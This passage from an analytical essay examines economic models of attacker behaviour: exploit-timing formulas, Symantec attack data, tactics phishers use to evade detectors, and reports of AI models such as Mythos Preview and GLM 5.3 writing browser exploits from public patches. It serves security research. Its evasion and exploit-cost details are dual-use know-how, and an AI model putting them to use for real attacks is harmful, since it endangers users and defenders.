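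The 2021 version adds time. Of N machines, the attacker's existing exploits can reach a share θ, and patching shrinks that number at a rate λ, so that Nθe^(−λt) machines remain after time t. A new exploit raises the share to θ′, costs C to develop and brings in r per machine. The attacker also values later income less, at a discount rate δ. The best time to introduce the new exploit is:

> T\* = (1/δ) × log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ′ − θ) × N ]

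The formula applies when the quantity in square brackets is at least 1. The wait increases with development cost and decreases with revenue per machine and the number of newly reachable machines. Faster patching also lengthens the wait, even though it makes the old exploit lose value sooner. The new exploit will lose value sooner too, so it is worth less to develop.

The formula is better at predicting whether a change lengthens or shortens the wait than at predicting how long the wait will be. If a new exploit gives access to hardly any additional machines, doubling its cost adds (log 2)/δ to the wait, which is 3.8 years at a discount rate of 20% a year. Allodi and colleagues derive only a rough lower bound of 100 to 400 days.

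Their main prediction is that mass attackers will use one exploit per version of a program. A second exploit for the same version would mostly reach machines the attacker can already break into. They also predict that attackers will favour vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit and will be slow to replace an exploit that works.

### Two million pairs of attacks

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on attack records from the security company Symantec. They collected the records in July 2013 from more than a million computers whose owners had agreed to share the data, with up to three years of attacks for each computer. They matched each attack to the vulnerability it targeted, and dropped 112 of the 1,573 attack signatures because these could refer to more than one vulnerability.

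They then paired attacks on the same machine and noted the delay between them. This gave 2,324,500 observations, each consisting of a pair of attacks, the delay and the kind of machine. If attackers avoid work, some pairs should be much more common than others.

| What the two attacks targeted | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| The same vulnerability | Highest |
| Different vulnerabilities in different versions of a program | Lower |
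| Different vulnerabilities in the same version | Lowest |

Repeated attacks on the same vulnerability were the most common kind for every type of software. The other two kinds were in the same order for browser plug-ins, but were too close in frequency to rank for server software. Office and other productivity software had no pairs of either of these two kinds.

Internet Explorer was an exception, with more attacks on different vulnerabilities in the same version than the model predicts. A single pair of vulnerabilities in version 7 accounted for the excess. The published exploit for one was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with different variable names. Allodi and colleagues count this as support for the model, because the second exploit took almost no work to write. They offered this explanation after seeing the data, but it is plausible, and the case is rare evidence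 of what attackers do when the fixed cost of a new exploit is close to zero.

Attackers replaced exploits slowly. About 800 days passed before a machine's next attack was more likely to target a new vulnerability than the old one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

Some of this persistence may not reflect attackers' choices. An automated attack can keep spreading long after its author has lost interest, and Symantec's software recorded those attempts too. The records may therefore overstate how popular old exploits were among attackers deciding what to use next.

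### Cheap exploits and valuable ones

Allodi and colleagues also estimated how the number of machines attacked varied with the delay between attacks and the features of the second vulnerability. These are the least-squares estimates, controlling for the country and type of user. The last column is calculated from the coefficients.

| Feature | Coefficient | Machines attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One more year between the attacks | −0.091 | 9% fewer |
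| Second vulnerability is easy to exploit | −0.464 | 37% fewer |
| Second vulnerability has a high impact | 0.236 | 27% more |
| Second vulnerability has a higher impact than the first | −0.209 | 19% fewer |

"Impact" means how much control the attacker gains over the machine. More attacks on high-impact vulnerabilities suggest attackers cared about the return as well as the cost, which fits a utility-maximising attacker better than one who picks the least costly exploit that works. In the last row, however, a vulnerability that has a high impact, and a higher one than its predecessor, is associated with only about 3% more attacked machines. Allodi and colleagues explain that an attacker who earns more from each machine needs fewer machines to cover the cost.

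They use the same reasoning for the second row. An exploit that takes little effort to develop needs fewer victims to be worthwhile, so the model predicts a negative coefficient, and they treat the result as evidence that attackers prefer easy vulnerabilities. But a reader who expected more attacks on the vulnerabilities attackers prefer would draw the opposite conclusion from the same coefficient. The regression only weakly supports this prediction unless one already accepts the model.

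Another difficulty is that the first row implies extremely slow patching. In the model, this coefficient measures how fast patching removes targets, and it is only 9% a year. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which patches could take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable systems, which is slow for a defender but still much faster than 9% a year. The recorded attempts probably include many against machines that had already been patched.

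The regressions explain at most 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Every coefficient is statistically significant, but with over two million observations, that is weak evidence that the model fits well.

Other explanations could produce the same pattern. Perhaps few people can write good exploits, and they are too busy to write more. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets. Or perhaps attackers struggle to find reliable suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The data can't rule this out, because they don't show who wrote or used each exploit.

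The model also leaves out attackers who want to get into one particular organisation. They may pay for a new exploit and use it only once, and Allodi and Massacci thought there was too little data to model this behaviour. The 2021 paper mentions criminals who target chip-and-PIN cards as a contrasting case, because they have a small set of exploits but update it quickly.

### Whether a new exploit is still expensive

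The Symantec data are from before 2014, and AI systems can now do some of the work that made exploits expensive. If C in the formula falls towards zero, attackers no longer have a reason to wait. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their attacker then becomes the "all-powerful" attacker of older models, who may deploy a new exploit at any time, even if it adds little.

In the earlier example, the attacker kept the old exploit because the new one cost 30,000 and would reach only 20,000 more machines. If an AI system could write the new exploit for 500, the attacker would switch immediately.

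*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, compares what AI systems have done in demonstrations with public records of vulnerabilities and attacks. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners, wrote exploits for browser engines within hours of seeing the public patches. A patch shows where the flaw was, so an attacker who works quickly can exploit the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using only information that was public when each release came out.

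These exploits cost money to produce. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. At 12%, an attacker needs about eight attempts per success on average, so a working exploit costs a little over $400 if each attempt costs $50. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) also describes exploit generation with leading models as often "highly resource-intensive" and notes that models frequently refuse to do it. Still, a few hundred dollars would be a small fixed cost for someone attacking thousands of machines.

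Records of real attacks have changed less than these demonstrations might suggest. The next table lists the main measures of speed. A CVE record is the public entry for a known vulnerability. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

| Measure | Reported by | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from CVE record to listing by CISA | Lbath and colleagues | 2–5 days (2022–2025) | 2–5 days (2026) |
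| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | Lbath and colleagues | 1–2 days (2020–2025) | 5 days (2026) |
| Mean time from patch to first observed attack | The security firm Mandiant | 63 days (2018–2019), 5 days (2023) | −7 days (2025) |
| Median time to exploitation | *Certifying Ghosts* | About 550 days (2019–2021) | 3–11 days (2024–2026) |

The negative figure means the average first attack came a week before the patch. Lbath and colleagues, who report Mandiant's estimates, point out that most of the fall had happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

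The fall in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) is much larger, but part of it arises because many of the slower attacks on recent vulnerabilities haven't happened yet. The paper groups vulnerabilities by year of publication and uses data up to 1 July 2026. Any attack in the data on a vulnerability published in 2025 came at most 546 days after publication, so the median for that year could not have been 550 days, whatever attackers did.

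Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of the record. That makes the years comparable, but their median would not reflect a decline in very long delays. Their figures therefore support the claim that nothing has changed less strongly than the claim that fast attacks haven't become faster.

Three of these measures cover only vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and the one for public exploit code doesn't show whether anybody used the code. So none of them shows how many vulnerabilities attackers ignored, which is the main thing the work-averse model has to explain. Attackers could exploit a few vulnerabilities within days and still ignore nearly all the others. The share they use is also harder to interpret now that the total is growing so fast. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October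 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. If attackers used the same number of new vulnerabilities in both years, the share would fall by more than half without any change in their behaviour.

*Certifying Ghosts* also found that a standard prediction score was a poor guide to which vulnerabilities attackers would exploit quickly. Of those exploited within a day, 42% had been given less than a 10% chance of exploitation. A defender who had fixed only the high-scoring vulnerabilities would therefore have missed many fast attacks. This doesn't show that attackers choose at random, since most vulnerabilities have low scores.

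Attackers have used AI agents in real incidents, but Lbath and colleagues report that no source yet attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. They think defenders may have kept pace, or attackers may not yet use agents at scale or in ways that the catalogues record. The public data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The work-averse model suggests another possibility, that a fall in C matters most when the attacker is running out of targets. If old exploits still work on most of the machines an attacker wants, a new one adds little revenue, and even a cheap exploit takes some effort to test and deploy. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

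Allodi and colleagues also treat the cost of keeping an old exploit working as negligible, because attackers can disguise it automatically in minutes. This assumption may matter more in future. If better detectors made each disguise expensive, attackers might replace exploits more often, even if new ones cost as much as before.

### What phishing pages reveal about evasion

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers who want to get past a detector usually reuse old methods and rarely compute gradients. A gradient shows how a classifier's score responds to small changes in each feature, and many attacks in the research literature use it to find a change that is as small as possible.

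Their main evidence comes from a security company that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector compares images of suspicious pages with those of well-known brands. In July 2022 it examined hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted domains, and gave an uncertain result for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might have been disguised to mislead the detector.

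They recorded the tactics on these 100 pages. Here are their counts, grouped into broader categories.

| Tactic | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Altering how the company's name or logo looked | 82 |
| Leaving out or replacing the name or logo | 41 |
| Changing forms, backgrounds or login text | 24 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several tactics. None of the tactics requires knowledge of how the detector works internally, and phishers have used some of them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers rely on methods that are "cheap but effective".

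They acknowledge that they can't be certain how attackers made these pages or why. A page that looks like guesswork could have come from a calculation, and the only way to be sure would be to ask the attacker. A missing logo may be a deliberate attempt to confuse the detector, or the phisher may not have bothered to copy it.

The sample is also biased towards clumsy attacks. It came from pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, so it excluded any page disguised well enough to be confidently classified as harmless. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, so they could have overlooked changes too faint for a person to notice. The study is good evidence that simple tactics are common, but it is a poor basis for estimating how rare sophisticated ones are.

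*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, draws on a different sample and gives a different impression. It covers messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had got past every automatic defence. The paper describes sophisticated evasion techniques as increasingly common. Boulila and colleagues had to build special software to see through "cloaking", which hides a page's real content from automatic inspection.

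The two studies don't contradict each other. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at pages for which a detector's result was uncertain, while Boulila and colleagues looked at emails that had passed all the filters and then been noticed by someone. Neither set is a random sample of what phishers send. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that no one has firm evidence of a real attacker using gradients, applying it to attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim and adds no new records.

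### A cheap method can make a large change

A phisher can remove a logo in almost no time, but doing so changes the page's appearance a lot. A subtle adjustment to a few pixels might also fool the detector with a much smaller change, but finding it could take days of work and a good substitute for the detector. A model that measures cost as distance from the original page would therefore rank removing the logo as the more costly attack, even though it takes less labour.

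So the phishing pages can support the idea that attackers save effort, but they are evidence against models that measure cost by the size of the change. A phisher who avoids planning may change far more than necessary, and a filter designed for the smallest successful change would then be designed for a different page from the one the phisher makes. Some of the extra change may also be a deliberate safety margin.

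A crude disguise has another drawback, because the page must still persuade a person. For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues obtained hundreds of phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector in late 2022. Most were "poorly crafted", and the researchers thought most people would probably suspect them. They then showed a selection, both crude and convincing, to 126 participants who didn't know the study was about phishing. The most convincing pages fooled nearly everyone, while most participants easily recognised some of the others.

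A profit-seeking phisher may still prefer a crude page to a careful one. Suppose the crude page deceives 1 visitor in 100 and the careful page deceives 3, each victim is worth 50, and the careful page costs 300 more in labor. The careful page earns 100 more per 100 visitors, so it needs 300 visitors to recover the extra cost. If a browser's blocklist catches it before then, the crude page would have made more money.

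*Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* cites earlier findings that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before a blocklist blocks it. Phishers can therefore profit from short-lived pages, so they have less reason to perfect each one. This is consistent with the crude pages in the records, but nobody has measured their makers' profits.

A contest shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a cost. In August and September 2021, security companies challenged contestants to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked to a visitor. Contestants could send as many test pages as they liked, but the organisers used the number of tests to break ties. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the records of the four teams that got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

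| Final place | Tests sent | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people, finishing on day 42 |
| Second | 343 | No published account of the method |
| Third | 608 | One person, finishing on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winning attack used the fewest tests but may have been among the most time-consuming for the people behind it, though they spent part of the 42 days waiting to see how others did. They had planned to use a method that needs many tests, but changed their minds when they saw that the leading team had sent only a few hundred.

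The winners minimised what the organisers penalised. A criminal who can send test pages for free has no reason to limit them, and might prefer the fourth team's approach. Lowd and Meek's count of test emails is a useful measure of difficulty, but it measures an attacker's cost well only if tests are expensive or likely to give the attacker away.

### How much an attacker can find out

A phisher can search for a small change only if the defender's system gives some sign of what works. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and this is the layer that most research on evasion tries to model.

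A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and rewriting the text wastes effort if the account was the problem. Facebook may also respond to the same post in different ways, such as removing it, banning the account or waiting to see what happens. Both problems make the least costly successful change harder to find, so a spammer may do better by trying several different approaches than by refining one.

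For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see and do. Organisations generally let outsiders both query a model and see its outputs, or do neither. They found that the attacks researchers study are possible in practice, but that researchers often overestimate what attackers can do, particularly by assuming more queries than real systems usually allow.

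This is a problem for models in which the attacker finds a near-minimal change through thousands of tests. It is less of a problem for email, where spammers can easily test their messages. The survey also describes access to AI systems, not how criminals behave. The researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and professional groups, so the results may not represent industry as a whole.

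Practitioners also disagree with most researchers about which part of an attack is expensive. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not calculating an evasive change. Measuring cost as the distance between an original item and its altered version leaves out this fixed cost.

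Research has paid little attention to such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 27% didn't mention economics. Only 5% tested malware, phishing or intrusion detection, while 63% used images.

### Attacks that never appear in the records

Many possible attacks may be missing from the records because they wouldn't be profitable. The security researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley are known for this argument, and Allodi and colleagues cite Herley for the point that a cost-sensitive attacker won't invest in every kind of attack. *SpacePhish* (2022) similarly says that real phishing attackers try to evade a detector only if they expect a positive return.

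A mass attack is profitable only if the average return per person approached exceeds the cost of approaching them. Suppose a fraud works on 1 person in 1,000 and brings in 200 from each victim. The average return is 0.20 per person approached, so if approaching each person costs 0.50, the fraud loses money. A security researcher could still show that the fraud works by demonstrating it on someone who would fall for it, but would be wrong to expect criminals to use it.

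If the cost of approaching each person fell to 0.10, the same fraud would become profitable. A defender can therefore take reassurance from years without such an attack only if the conditions that made it unprofitable are likely to last.

The argument is hard to test, because attacks that nobody tried and attacks that nobody detected are both missing from the records. There are also few public records of attacks on AI systems. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures in August 2022, they got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Companies don't have to publicise their failures, and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners partly to estimate how many incidents the media had missed.

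Some attacks in public lists are not evidence about criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had described as real-world attacks. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, and others would not have achieved anything a real attacker was likely to want.

Even a complete list of attacks would not include their costs. Rental prices for exploits on underground markets offer some evidence, since they show what criminals are willing to pay. But each price includes the developer's profit as well as costs, and the developer can spread those costs over many customers. A researcher would need the developer's accounts to learn what the exploit cost to create.
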